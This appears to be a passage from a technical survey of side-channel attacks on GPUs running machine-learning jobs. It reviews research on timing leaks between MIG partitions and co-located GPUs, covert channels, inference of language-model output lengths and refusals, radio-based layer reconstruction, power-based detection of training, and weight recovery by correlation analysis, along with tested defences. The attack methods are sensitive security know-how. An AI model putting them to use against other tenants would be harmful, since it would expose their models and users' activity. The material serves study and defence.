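The same traces show the two phases of inference. Prefill runs a few long kernels, which produce a weak signal, while decode runs many short ones, which produce a strong one. The length of the decode phase indicates how many tokens the model wrote. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, with outputs of 30 to 100 tokens, the attacker got the exact count 97.4% of the time. Prompt length was harder to infer. Gu and colleagues could distinguish lengths only in steps of about 15 tokens, with over 90% accuracy, and the prefill phase of Llama-3.2 1B was too short to be much use.

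The token counts were exact partly because the victim ran slowly. Outputs of 30 to 32 tokens took between about 1.7 and 1.9 seconds, nearly 60 milliseconds per token, and the attacker took a reading every 0.2 milliseconds. Well-tuned software would run a model of this size many times faster on an H100, so outputs differing by one token would finish much closer together. It is unclear whether replaying a recorded decode step with a single command would hide the barriers, since the GPU still has to run the recorded kernels one after another.

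The attack on output length also assumes that the victim handles one request at a time. If several requests run together, the signal drops each time one finishes, so the attacker can see the output lengths but can't match them to prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that people mostly use MIG for light workloads, where single requests are common. That seems plausible for a personal assistant or a development machine, but less so for a public service that groups requests to save money.

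Activity in other partitions adds noise, because the attacker can't tell whose barriers caused a delay. Gu and colleagues measured the effect with a program that deliberately sent bits across partitions. The channel's capacity fell from 1,570 bits per second to 770 when two other programs each launched 3,000 kernels per second. They didn't report how much the noise would reduce the accuracy of model identification.

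The leak occurs on both the H100 and the H200, but launching kernels on the older A100 and A30 doesn't trigger barriers, so the attack on language models fails on those GPUs. NVIDIA told Gu and colleagues that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate partitions better and weaken the signal, but gave few details.

They also couldn't test MIG together with confidential computing, because NVIDIA hadn't yet released a driver that supported both. According to NVIDIA's documentation, this combination protects against cache side channels. The restricted timers that Asad and Grunseid found on confidential GPUs might make the attack harder, although an attacker can sometimes use a thread that increments a counter as a clock instead.

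Some of the signals revealed more than the job's shape. Gu and colleagues ran an object-detection network on 50 traffic-camera pictures and could tell light traffic from heavy with an F1 score of 83%, because the network does extra work for each object it finds. In another test, they identified which of 20 prompts a mixture-of-experts model was processing, with a score of 99%. Such a model sends different tokens to different parts of the network. The prompts were all the same length, so length couldn't have distinguished them, but they had been chosen to take different routes through the model.

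### Page migration on the GH200

NVIDIA's GH200 combines a CPU and a Hopper GPU, the same generation as the H100, in one module. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, and the system moves data that the GPU uses often into the GPU's own memory. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) showed that this data movement leaks information between MIG partitions.

The GPU counts its reads from each 2 MB region of CPU memory. By default, when a count reaches 256, the GPU alerts the driver, which moves the 64 KB page that the GPU read most recently. The GPU has 256 of these counters, in eight sets of 32, and all partitions share them. If a program needs a counter from a full set, the GPU reassigns one from another region, usually the least recently used one.

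An attacker can detect this by reading a page 254 times, waiting, and then reading it twice more. If the attacker's counter is still there, it reaches 256 and the page moves, which the attacker notices because later reads are faster. If the victim has used enough other regions in the meantime, the counter is gone, so the count starts again and the page stays where it is.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues used these lost counters to identify which of ten small GPU programs a victim was running, with an F1 score of up to 94.5%. They had to modify the programs so that the programs' data stayed in CPU memory. A victim whose data is in GPU memory doesn't use the counters, so this method reveals little about an ordinary language model that fits on the GPU.

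The attacker can learn more from how long the driver takes to move a page. After the 256th read, the driver has to process the alert, choose where to put the page and start the copy. On an idle system, the attacker can make another 20 to 30 reads before the page moves. The wait is longer if the driver is busy with another tenant's work, such as allocating memory or launching kernels. The attacker counts the extra reads and then switches to a new page, since a page that has moved can't trigger the process again. This can give about 17,000 measurements per second.

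Nazaraliyev and colleagues identified 20 language models from these delays, the same list that Gu and colleagues used, with F1 scores of 92% to 94% depending on the classifier. These scores came from one machine. When Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained a classifier on an academic research server and tested it on a GH200 from the cloud company Lambda, which had different driver and software versions, accuracy fell to 72%. That is still far above the 5% expected from guessing, and is probably a better guide to what an attacker could do without access to the victim's exact set-up. The cross-machine test relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, which an attacker who arrived later would miss.

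The same delays can expose work on the CPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues identified standard CPU test programs with an F1 score of up to 89%, even though the victim wasn't using the GPU.

They also estimated how many tokens a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. In this test, the attacker already knew that the model was Gemma 3 1B, and the model handled one request at a time. The test used only 20 prompts of 8 to 18 tokens each, and outputs ranged from 9 to 128 tokens.

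Two features of the experiment make the result look better than it would on a real service. The attacker found the end of the output by detecting the victim's program shutting down, but a normal server keeps running between requests, so it gives no such signal. The victim was also very slow, taking about 39 seconds to write 128 tokens, or roughly 0.3 seconds per token, so an error of 4.6 tokens corresponds to about 1.4 seconds. If a server wrote 100 tokens per second and the attacker's timing error stayed the same, the estimate would be off by about 140 tokens.

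NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider the leak a security issue, but their results show that a shared driver can leak information even when MIG separates the hardware. Giving each tenant a virtual machine with its own driver might help, but NVIDIA doesn't support that on the GH200's type of CPU. On other systems, it might not be enough. *MIGraine*, which Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite, reports leakage through page faults even between partitions in separate virtual GPUs.

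### Where strangers share a GPU

Cloud and company servers can put several users on one GPU. Tenants in containers (isolated environments on one operating system) share the host's driver and may take turns on the whole GPU or each have a MIG partition. With NVIDIA's vGPU software, each tenant has a virtual machine with its own driver, and software on the host coordinates them. Miao and colleagues estimate that a GPU typically serves 10 to 30 users for virtual desktops and 4 to 16 for company workstations. Inference services may also run several models on the same GPU.

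The attacks described here need a tenant who can run code on the victim's GPU. Someone who only sends prompts to a hosted model can't run a timing program on its GPU, even if thousands of other people use the same model. The experiments all began with the attacker's and victim's programs already on the same GPU. Researchers have shown ways to get a program onto the same machine as a chosen victim in some clouds, but the accuracy figures here don't include the chance that this step fails.

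When each tenant has a whole GPU, tenants no longer share time slices, caches, memory banks or image engines. This also removes the barrier signals between partitions and the competition between tenants for the GH200's migration counters. Tenants on different GPUs may still share a driver, host memory or the links between GPUs. Nazaraliyev and colleagues expect that driver delays could remain visible on servers with several GH200 modules.

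This protection leaves more GPU memory unused when the model is small. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB as 16-bit numbers, so the model needs at least two 80 GB H100s, and there is little reason to share them. Vaswani and colleagues had such large jobs in mind when they gave each job a whole Graphcore chip. The weights of GPT-Neo 1.3B need only about 2.6 GB, so a tenant who rented a whole H100 to run it privately would leave most of the memory unused.

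## Timing by a tenant on another GPU in the same server

Tenants who each have a whole GPU can still slow each other down, because their data may pass through the same PCIe switch, NVLink connection or host memory. A tenant can therefore learn something about its neighbour's job by timing its own transfers.

### What separate GPUs share

A server often contains more devices than its CPU can connect to directly. In *Invisible Probe*, Tan, Wan and colleagues give the example of a deep-learning server with eight GPUs, four solid-state drives and a fast network card, whose CPU provides only three full-width PCIe connections. Manufacturers therefore add PCIe switches, which let several devices share one connection.

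GPUs in the same server may share a bus, which engineers usually treat as a performance problem. *PipeOffload* (2025) reports that neighbouring GPUs in an A100 server share a switch and can interfere with each other's transfers to and from the host. *Memory Offloading for Large Language Model Inference with Latency SLO Guarantees* (2025) notes that the bandwidth available to one GPU fluctuates depending on whether others on the same bus are busy. A tenant who measures this fluctuation can use it as a side channel to infer when the other GPUs are transferring data.

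Some newer server CPUs have enough PCIe lanes to give each GPU its own connection, but the GPUs can still compete for host memory. According to *Vortex* (2025), four GPUs connected this way can together move data in one direction about as fast as the CPU's main memory can handle. If they send and receive at the same time, they can need more bandwidth than the memory has.

GPUs in large servers also share NVLink hardware. In an H100 server, all eight GPUs connect through the same four NVLink switches, according to NVIDIA's guide to the software that manages the switches.

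### PCIe congestion

The receiver on a PCIe link reports its free buffer space to the sender, which holds back any packet that wouldn't fit. If a GPU fills a shared link, packets from the other devices have to wait. In 2021, Tan and colleagues measured this wait using a network card that shared a switch with the victim's GPU. Their attacker, on another machine, repeatedly read four bytes of the server's memory through the card, without involving the server's CPU. Each read took about 1.3 microseconds when the link was quiet and 9.6 when a large array was moving to the GPU and back.

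The victim trained one of ten models, and a classifier identified it correctly every time. This was a fairly easy test, because the models ranged from logistic regression to Inception-v3, a deep image-recognition network, and the attacker had profiled all ten beforehand. Tan and colleagues also tried to identify the individual layers of a model, but could not tell where one layer's traffic ended and the next began. They also could not find a public cloud that offered the network connection this attack needs.

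Side, Yao and Zhang objected in *LockedDown* (2022) that GPUs nearly always have their own PCIe lanes. The objection is reasonable for desktop computers and servers with few GPUs, but the A100 server in *PipeOffload* shows that machines used for large models can have shared switches.

The attack in *LockedDown* uses contention on a single GPU's bus, so both tenants have to share that GPU. It is relevant here mainly because it uses pinned memory. To copy ordinary memory to a GPU, the software first has to move the data into a pinned buffer. On the GPU that Side and colleagues tested, this extra step limited transfers to 4.6 GB/s of a possible 15.8 GB/s. Copies from memory that was already pinned reached 12.2 GB/s, and their timing was steady enough for a program in one virtual machine to detect another's copies. Two cooperating programs could send each other 20 to 90 kilobits per second.

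### Traffic between GPUs

*Beyond the Bridge* (2024) describes a similar effect between an attacker and a victim on separate V100 GPUs connected by NVLink. The attacker's measurement took 28,356 clock cycles when the victim was not sending data and 68,368 when it was.

In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) extended this work and found that NVIDIA's performance counters also leak information. Some counters measure only the user's own traffic, but others measure all traffic on the link, including other users'. While a victim rendered five frames in Blender, a 3D graphics program, the attacker saw five separate bursts in the link's total traffic.

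Zhang and colleagues could identify which of 18 programs a victim was running by monitoring the link, with an F1 score of up to 97.8%. The programs included deep-learning models and physics simulations. In a separate test that used only timing, two colluding programs communicated at 70.6 kilobits per second, with 4.8% of the bits wrong.

The counters also leaked information between virtual machines on Google Cloud. Each machine had its own GPUs, but an unused NVLink still connected them. The attacker couldn't send traffic over this link to cause contention, and so couldn't use timing. But the counters still changed with the victim's activity, and the attacker could use them to identify which 3D character the victim was rendering, with an F1 score above 88%. NVIDIA has released a driver update that can restrict the counters, but an attacker who controls their own virtual machine may be able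 to install an older driver, as in the earlier *Leaky DNN* attack.

These tests used P100 and V100 GPUs. Zhang and colleagues left the later version of NVLink and the switches that join A100s for future work, so it is unclear how much of the leak remains on current servers. A job that fits on one GPU has little reason to use NVLink.

### How page lookups slow another tenant's reads

In November 2026, Song and colleagues reported a leak between GPUs that need to share only host memory, not a PCIe switch or NVLink. Their workstation had two RTX 6000 Ada GPUs on separate PCIe ports. Both GPUs reached host memory through the same memory controller, the circuit that handles a CPU's requests to main memory.

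The IOMMU translates the addresses a GPU issues for pinned host memory and keeps recent translations in a small cache called the IOTLB. If a translation isn't there, the IOMMU has to do a page-table walk, which means reading several levels of tables, most of which may be in main memory.

The number of walks depends on how many different pages the GPU uses. With 4 KB pages, a GPU that keeps writing to the same 1 MB uses only 256 pages, and the IOTLB may be able to hold all their translations. A GPU that writes at the same speed across 256 MB uses 65,536 pages and will probably need many more walks.

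Earlier attacks relied on two devices sharing an IOTLB. In *IOTLB-SC*, a programmable chip detected the memory accesses of a GPU running database software. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025) describes another such attack, DevIOus, which can use GPUs or network cards. On Song and colleagues' workstation, each GPU had its own IOMMU and IOTLB, so those attacks wouldn't work. But the tables for both IOMMUs were in the same main memory, so one GPU's page-table walks could delay the other GPU's reads.

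To detect the delays, the attacker pins a buffer in host memory and runs a small program on their GPU to read it. Each value in the buffer gives the location of the next one to read, so the GPU can't start a read until the previous one finishes. Each read therefore takes one round trip to host memory, normally about 870 nanoseconds on the workstation. The attacker needs no performance counters, and, as on a shared GPU, encrypting the victim's traffic doesn't prevent the measurement.

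### Testing the explanation

Song and colleagues tested this explanation by changing one condition at a time. The first three comparisons in the table come from the workstation and the last from a server with two CPUs, each with its own memory controller.

| Comparison | Signal | Little or no signal |
|---|---|---|
| Size of region, with writes at 4 GB/s | Large region: reads 80 ns slower than with the small region | Small region: no slowdown compared with idle |
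| IOMMU | On: reads 70–79 ns slower, AUC 0.87–1.00 | Off: 0.5 ns faster, AUC 0.57 |
| Direction, with a 256 MiB region | GPU writes to host: 80 ns slower | GPU reads from host: less than 1 ns |
| Memory controller | Same as victim's: 336 ns slower | Different from victim's: 0.3 ns |

At 4 GB/s, the delay grew with the size of the region up to about 24 MiB, so the attacker is measuring more than how fast the victim sends data. Above that size the delay levelled off, which limits what the attacker can learn. In the test that yielded 0.86 bits per reading, the classifier confused the three largest of the five regions with one another.

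The best evidence for page-table walks is that the signal disappeared when Song and colleagues turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned it back on. This test also helps rule out the CPU's cache as the cause. Intel CPUs can put data from devices straight into this cache, so writes to a small region might rarely reach main memory, while writes to a large region would overflow the cache into main memory. But this overflow should still happen with the IOMMU off, so it would not explain why the signal disappeared.

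The evidence is still indirect, since nobody counted the walks. Turning the IOMMU off also changes how the GPU addresses memory, which Song and colleagues acknowledge might have contributed to the result. They couldn't repeat the test on their other two machines because they didn't administer them, so the cause there is less certain.

Page-table walks can't be the only source of delay. A memory-intensive CPU program slowed the attacker's reads by up to 210 nanoseconds, even though its own memory accesses don't go through the IOMMU. A good part of the 336-nanosecond delay on the two-CPU server may therefore come from ordinary competition for memory.

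The memory-controller result is easier to interpret. Song and colleagues checked which CPU each GPU was attached to, made 40 paired measurements per condition and found no overlap between the two conditions. The pattern held when they moved the attacker to the other CPU, with a delay of 381 nanoseconds for a victim on the same controller and 0.3 nanoseconds for one on the other. Whatever its exact cause, the delay requires the two tenants to share a controller.

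Two colluding tenants can use the delays to send messages. One writes across many pages to send a 1 and pauses to send a 0. A 512-bit message sent at 20 bits per second arrived without errors, though later transmissions at that speed had 1% to 2% of their bits wrong. At 100 bits per second, the error rate was about 9%. The channel is thousands of times slower than the NVLink channel, but at 20 bits per second it could still send a 256-bit encryption key in about 13 seconds.

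### Estimating output length

A victim who isn't cooperating produces a much weaker signal. On the workstation, a language model with CPU offloading slowed the attacker's reads by only about 6 nanoseconds. Most of the model's traffic was weights going to the GPU, and that traffic had little effect on the reads. The signal seems to have come from the smaller flow of activations and cache data going back to the host.

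The normal read time could drift by 250 to 400 nanoseconds within a minute, far more than the signal, so Song and colleagues' detector compares each reading with the attacker's recent readings. It treats a sustained rise as the start of an answer and a return to normal as its end. The attacker learns how an answer's duration relates to its length from one run of the victim's software, then applies that relationship to a new run.

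On the two-CPU server, the estimates put outputs in almost exactly the right order. The Spearman correlation was between 0.95 and 0.998 for five models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from three families. The researchers set the length of each output in advance, and the main reported correlation of 0.99 covers only runs in which the detector separated the requests cleanly.

For the three larger models, it did so in six of nine new runs. In the other three, it either missed more than half the requests or reported more than twice as many as there were. An attacker in a real data centre wouldn't have a list of the actual requests to check against, so they might not know which runs to trust.

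When the model's outputs could end naturally, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. Only about a third of them did so before the limit of 256 tokens. The rest were all cut off at that length, which left the attacker fewer differences in length to rank. A test with longer natural answers would better show how the attack performs in ordinary use.

Song and colleagues also compared the attack with a simple baseline, a coarse measure of the victim's utilisation, at classifying each output as short, medium or long. The timing method beat the baseline only for Llama-3.1-8B and tied with it on most of the other models, so it failed the test the researchers had set in advance. They claim only that the timing carries information about output length, not that it works better than a simpler measure. If a tenant can already see how busy the neighbouring GPU is, the timed reads may add little.

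The attack also worked on a second serving program, SGLang, with a correlation of 0.996. The SGLang victim sent about 6 GB/s back to the host and generated only about three tokens per second, whether or not the attacker was taking measurements. At that speed, a 256-token answer takes about 84 seconds, so the attacker has plenty of time to measure it.

Both the output-length attack and the refusal attack work only if host memory is already busy. On an otherwise idle server, the detector found nothing until the attacker added memory traffic, after which it detected all 30 periods of activity. Other tenants might create this load, but an attacker who creates it uses resources and is easier for the operator to notice.

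### Inferring refusals

The refusal attack depends on refusals being shorter than answers. Song and colleagues scored it with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of refusals and the share of answers that the attacker identifies correctly. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | New runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 0.955 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.65 and 0.82; the detector split the requests incorrectly in the third run |
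| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | Chance in one run; the detector failed to separate the requests in two |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | No difference in duration |

Mistral-7B refused only two of 22 forbidden requests and answered the rest at full length, so the attack had almost no refusals to detect. The attack's failure on Llama is harder to explain, because Llama's answers took about 90 to 120 seconds longer than its refusals. Even in the one run where the detector separated the requests, the attack did no better than guessing.

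The attack would also perform worse than the balanced score suggests on a service where refusals are rare. If a model refuses 10 of 1,000 requests and the attacker is right 82% of the time about both refusals and answers, the attacker would flag about eight real refusals and 178 ordinary answers. Only about 4% of the flagged requests would be refusals. At the best score, 0.955, the share would be about 18%. An attacker could learn more from repeated observations of the same user, but would need a way to tell that the requests came from that user.

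### Serving systems that showed no leak

The successful attacks used models with some of their weights in host memory. Many services instead keep the weights on the GPU and move only the KV cache. Song and colleagues tested this arrangement with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and LMCache, which stores vLLM's KV cache in host memory. They ran a 7-billion-parameter model on a rented server with newer Blackwell GPUs and tried four ways to produce a signal.

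| Workload | Traffic from GPU to host | AUC for detecting activity |
|---|---|---|
| Most requests reuse stored cache data | Short bursts, median near zero | 0.497 |
| No requests reuse it, so the GPU writes more | Short bursts | 0.495 |
| 48 requests at once | Short bursts, up to 8.47 GB/s | 0.495 |
| Only 256 MiB of host memory for the cache | 1.0 GB/s on average | 0.496 |

All four results are at chance. The attacker couldn't tell whether the model was running or how much it wrote. An attempt to detect whether a request had reused stored data did little better, with an AUC of 0.522. Running up to four copies of the serving system kept traffic flowing more of the time, but total traffic reached only about 0.85 GB/s and the attacker still detected nothing.

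The likely reason is that vLLM and LMCache write to the host in bursts of about 16 milliseconds, between periods of computation. In a test with artificial traffic, a continuous 50 GB/s stream gave an AUC of 0.85, while bursts at the same peak speed gave 0.54. But the bursts averaged only about 8 GB/s, so either the pauses or the lower average speed could have hidden the signal. When both streams averaged 8 GB/s, the AUCs were 0.57 and 0.54, from only ten measurements each. The SGLang attack ran on a different machine, so it doesn't settle the question either.

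Song and colleagues then varied the average write speed and the share of time the GPU spent writing. They found no leak below an average of about 2 GB/s. To reach that speed, the 80-layer model in the earlier KV cache example would have to write the cache data for about 6,100 tokens to host memory every second. Above 2 GB/s, the delay generally grew as the traffic became faster or steadier. At 8 GB/s, the delay was 2.2 nanoseconds when the GPU was writing a quarter of the time and 4.5 nanoseconds when it was writing continuously.

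The 2 GB/s figure is not a reliable safety limit. Each point came from 15 or 16 pairs of measurements in a single run, and at several points the normal read time drifted by tens of nanoseconds. Song and colleagues call the results indicative. In their workstation tests, the attacker detected a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was sending less than 1 GB/s to the host. The minimum detectable rate probably depends on the machine and on how the job writes its data.

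Average speed doesn't reliably predict risk above or below the limit. A 7-billion-parameter model with heavy offloading had an average speed similar to that of the smaller models that leaked, but the attacker couldn't detect it (AUC 0.53). It took about 1.3 seconds per token, which spread its traffic thinly and left more time for the normal read time to drift.

Another reason busy services are difficult targets is that the detector merged requests a second or less apart. When the victim handled two requests at a time, the detector reported only two periods of activity for 60 requests. The attack as demonstrated therefore needs a service that handles one request at a time, with gaps of at least a couple of seconds. Song and colleagues suggest that a better detector could separate overlapping requests, but they haven't built one.

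Confidential computing might also weaken the signal, although it isn't designed to. On the workstation, direct transfers with pinned memory produced a signal, but copies through an intermediate buffer didn't. Current confidential GPUs use such buffers for their encrypted transfers. Song and colleagues didn't test confidential mode, and newer hardware that lets the GPU access private memory directly could remove this protection.

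All these language-model tests used inference. Dense training that fits on one GPU sends little data back to the host between checkpoints, so it should be a poor target. Training that offloads activations and gradients may send much more. Song and colleagues list large checkpoint writes among the workloads that could leak, but didn't test them.

### Separate controllers and constant memory use

Song and colleagues tested two defences. One places tenants who don't trust each other on different memory controllers, which reduced the delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. On the rented server, it reduced the AUC from 0.955 to 0.551, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. This defence works whether the delay comes from page-table walks or from other memory traffic. But the operator has to know which GPU and which memory belong to each controller, and can separate only two groups of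 tenants on a server with two controllers.

The other defence makes the victim always use the same amount of host memory. Song and colleagues had the victim add extra writes so that a job with a small memory region looked like one with a large one. They then let the attacker retrain the detector against the defence.

| Extra memory region | Attacker's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 |
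| 64 MiB | 0.70 |
| 256 MiB | 0.47 |
| Comparison between two identical workloads | 0.49 |

With 256 MiB, the attacker could no longer tell the two regions apart. The test doesn't show that this would protect output length, which the attacker infers from when the activity starts and stops. To hide the length, the victim would probably have to continue the extra writes after the answer ended. Constant memory use is also insufficient if the writing speed varies, because speed affects the delay once the region is large. Song and colleagues didn't measure the full cost of either defence.

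They also suggest using larger memory pages, but haven't properly tested this. With 2 MiB pages, a 256 MiB region needs 128 translations instead of 65,536, so the IOMMU should need far fewer page-table walks. An early attempt on the workstation made no difference to the signal, but the researchers couldn't confirm that the IOMMU was using the larger pages. Turning the IOMMU off removed the signal on the workstation, but it isn't a sensible defence on a shared server, because the IOMMU stops one tenant's device from reading or changing another tenant's memory.

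## Power and electromagnetic signals during execution

A chip's circuits draw current whenever they work, and changing currents produce electromagnetic signals that a nearby probe or antenna can pick up. Measuring these signals doesn't require an account on the server, access to the bus or control of any software.

Attackers can analyse the signals in two ways. In phase reading, they look for changes in overall activity. A chip draws different amounts of power when it computes, moves data or waits, so even a slow recording can show how long each step takes, the order of the layers or the type of job. In correlation analysis, they look for the values the chip is processing. They predict how each possible value of a weight would affect the signal, then check which prediction best fits many fast measurements.

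| Sensor | Readings per second | What researchers inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter for a whole facility (simulated) | 2 or more | Whether a large training run was under way |
| Clamp around one GPU's power cables | 38,000 to 10 million | Training, inference or other work |
| Antenna up to 6 metres from a GPU | 8 million, reduced to 10,000 | Order and dimensions of layers |
| Probe on or beside the chip | 10 to 20 billion | Individual weights |

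### Reading layers from across a room

*Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented by Xiao, Feng and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes ModelSpy, an attack that works much like AM radio. A GPU's memory clocks and voltage regulators constantly emit radio signals whose strength changes when the GPU reads or writes memory. Layers use memory at different rates and for different lengths of time, so the signal strength rises and falls in steps as the network runs.

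The attacker records the signal at 5 GHz, just below the nearest Wi-Fi band, then filters out noise and keeps 10,000 readings per second. ResNet-101 takes about 0.1 seconds to run on these GPUs, so the attacker has to work out the whole network from about 1,000 readings. A neural network labels each reading with a layer type, and further small networks estimate each layer's dimensions.

Training these networks takes many labelled examples, and matching a radio recording to the layers that produced it is laborious. NVIDIA's profiling tool can record memory traffic and layer labels together, so Xiao and colleagues pretrained their system on memory recordings from 2,300 networks, with added noise, and needed radio recordings from only 260 more to finish the training. Pretraining raised layer-type accuracy from 92.5% to 97.6%. It helps because the radio signal largely follows memory traffic.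 The antenna provides a rough version of the traffic rates that earlier attackers measured on the memory bus, without requiring access to the wires.

Xiao and colleagues tested ModelSpy on another 260 networks, which had between 2 and 152 layers, and on five consumer GPUs: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. With the antenna one metre away, it labelled 97.6% of the running time with the correct layer type and estimated 94.0% of the layer settings correctly. The first figure overstates the attack's accuracy, because mislabelling a very short layer hardly affects it. To correct the predicted sequence of layers, the attacker would have had to insert, delete or replace about 14 layers for every 100 in the network, or 20 for ResNet-101.

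On the 3060 Ti, the accuracy for layer types was still 86.7% at five metres, but it fell to 42.3% at seven. A concrete wall reduced the accuracy for layer settings only from 88.4% to 85.7%. Adversarial images made with the reconstructed networks fooled the original networks about 20 percentage points more often than images made with a mixture of common network designs.

The attack works better when the attacker trains the system on the same type of GPU and the same software as the victim's. When Xiao and colleagues trained the system on one generation of GPU and tested it on the other, it identified layer types with an average accuracy of 70.5%. The average was 66.9% when they trained it on PyTorch and tested it on TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. Training on both libraries restored most of the lost accuracy.

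All these tests used a single GPU in an ordinary computer. In a data centre, metal enclosures would weaken the signal, and many GPUs would be emitting signals at once. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the GPUs' signals but haven't tested this. They also show a recording of a Llama language model with a visible repeating pattern, but don't report reconstructing the model from it.

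### Telling training from inference

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU. Their observer is an inspector who wants to know whether a company is training models in breach of an agreement. The inspector puts a clamp around the GPU's power cables to measure the power draw, and the company's software can't falsify the clamp's readings.

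The dataset contained 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of other work. When tested on models excluded from its training data, a classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class. Training was easy to recognise because each step ends with a weight update, which spends most of its time waiting for memory and so draws less power than the forward and backward passes before it. Very fast measurements were unnecessary, since accuracy was still 94.6% with about 38,000 readings per second.

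The inference recordings contained only prompt processing (prefill), not decode. Like a weight update, decode spends much of its time waiting for memory, so it may resemble a weight update more than prefill does. The 97% figure therefore may not apply to a normal language-model service.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested ways to disguise training. The most effective used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. When they hid these short updates among long periods of inference, a classifier trained on other disguises but not this one detected 48% to 88% of the recordings. Adding a rule to detect the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% in the models where Gargiulo and Kulp measured it.

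A meter for a whole facility is much slower, but the power draw of a large training job also follows a slow cycle. The GPUs compute together at high power and then exchange gradients at lower power, roughly once per second. Inference on a busy service has no such cycle because requests arrive and finish at irregular times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a facility in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* to see whether a meter could distinguish training from inference.

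The rhythm in a training run's power draw is hard to detect mainly because it drifts, since every GPU has to wait for the slowest one. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the frequency typically drifted by 0.4 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues instead looked for the most plausible slowly changing frequency over five minutes. This method detected at least 96% of training runs, even with much larger drift, while wrongly flagging 1% of inference workloads. The meter had to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second, because a one-second average would cancel out a one-second cycle.

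An operator could hide the rhythm of training by varying the amount of work in each step. The most extreme version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small-scale tests, training this way also took 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same loss.

These detection rates depend on how realistic the simulation is. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training power from earlier work on electricity grids, but had to build the inference model themselves. They acknowledge that other equipment with a similar rhythm could trigger the detector.

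Some evidence indicates that power use differs by job type above the level of a single chip. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements of GPUs, servers, and racks or rows of racks that showed separate prompt and token-generation phases. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly steady load that can last for days or months, and inference demand as randomly varying. A facility's hourly electricity record might therefore suggest that it is training a large model.

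Identifying the model would be harder. A one-second step could come from a small model on a few GPUs or a large one on thousands, and total power would only partly distinguish these cases. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson and colleagues tried to tell one model from another.

### Finding one weight by correlation

A neural network consists mostly of multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply an input by a weight and add the result to a running sum. The chip keeps the sum in a register, a small storage location next to its arithmetic circuits. Each bit that flips in the register uses energy, so the attacker can estimate an operation's power by counting the flipped bits.

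Suppose the register holds 4 and the chip adds $wx$, where the attacker knows the input $x$ but not the weight $w$. If $w=3$ and $x=2$, the sum changes from 4 (0100 in binary) to 10 (1010), which flips three bits. The attacker submits five inputs, measures the power each time and calculates how many bits each candidate weight would flip. The power readings in this example are invented.

| Input | Flips if weight is 1 | Flips if weight is 3 | Flips if weight is 5 | Measured power |
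|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 18 |

The attacker then compares each column of predictions $h_i$ with the power readings $p_i$, using the correlation coefficient

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2 \, \sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}$$

where the bars mean averages. The result is 0.35 for a weight of 1, 0.92 for 3 and −0.68 for 5, so 3 is the best guess. The attacker can now calculate the new sum and use it to find the next weight.

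The method needs known inputs, weights that stay the same throughout the measurements, and enough knowledge of the software to know the order of the additions. The attacker also has to measure at the right moment, because each weight affects the signal only briefly.

### Why parallel work hides a weight

A real accelerator performs many operations at once, and the probe measures their combined effect. Assume that $N$ operations contribute equally and independently to each reading, and that the weight the attacker wants is used in $k$ of them. If the attacker predicts the flips for all $k$ and adds them up, the best possible correlation is

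$$r = \sqrt{\frac{k}{N}}$$

For one operation among 10,000, this is 0.01. With $n$ traces, wrong guesses typically produce correlations of around $1/\sqrt{n}$ by chance. With tens of thousands of candidates, the luckiest wrong guess may reach four times that. To stand out, the right guess therefore needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16N}{k}$$

traces, or 160,000 in this example. Real measurements need more, because of other noise and because the GPU doesn't always perform an operation at exactly the same time.

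Large models are also harder to attack because the attacker has to repeat the analysis for each weight, although the same traces work for many weights. Any mistake affects the predictions for later weights and layers.

### Weights from Jetson boards and tensor cores

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used correlation analysis to recover weights from two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras and robots. They assumed that the attacker has the device, already knows the network's architecture and can remove the heatsink. On the Jetson Nano, they placed a probe between two capacitors in the chip's power supply.

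Using up to 20 million traces from the Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues recovered 9,564 weights and biases from the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network. Recording took ten days, and the analysis took about six minutes per weight. At that rate, a million weights would take more than 11 years on one computer, although an attacker could divide the work among many. The researchers did not recover a whole model, and they say doing so would take the resources of a well-funded company or state.

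The newer Jetson Orin Nano was harder to attack in one respect, because its software multiplies up to four 8-bit weights by their inputs and adds the products in a single operation. In a deeper layer, each group of four weights therefore has about 4.3 billion possible combinations. An attacker who controls the inputs can set three inputs to zero and find one weight at a time. This is easy in the first layer but much harder in later ones, whose inputs are the outputs of earlier layers. Horvath and colleagues recovered 316 weights, all from the first layer.

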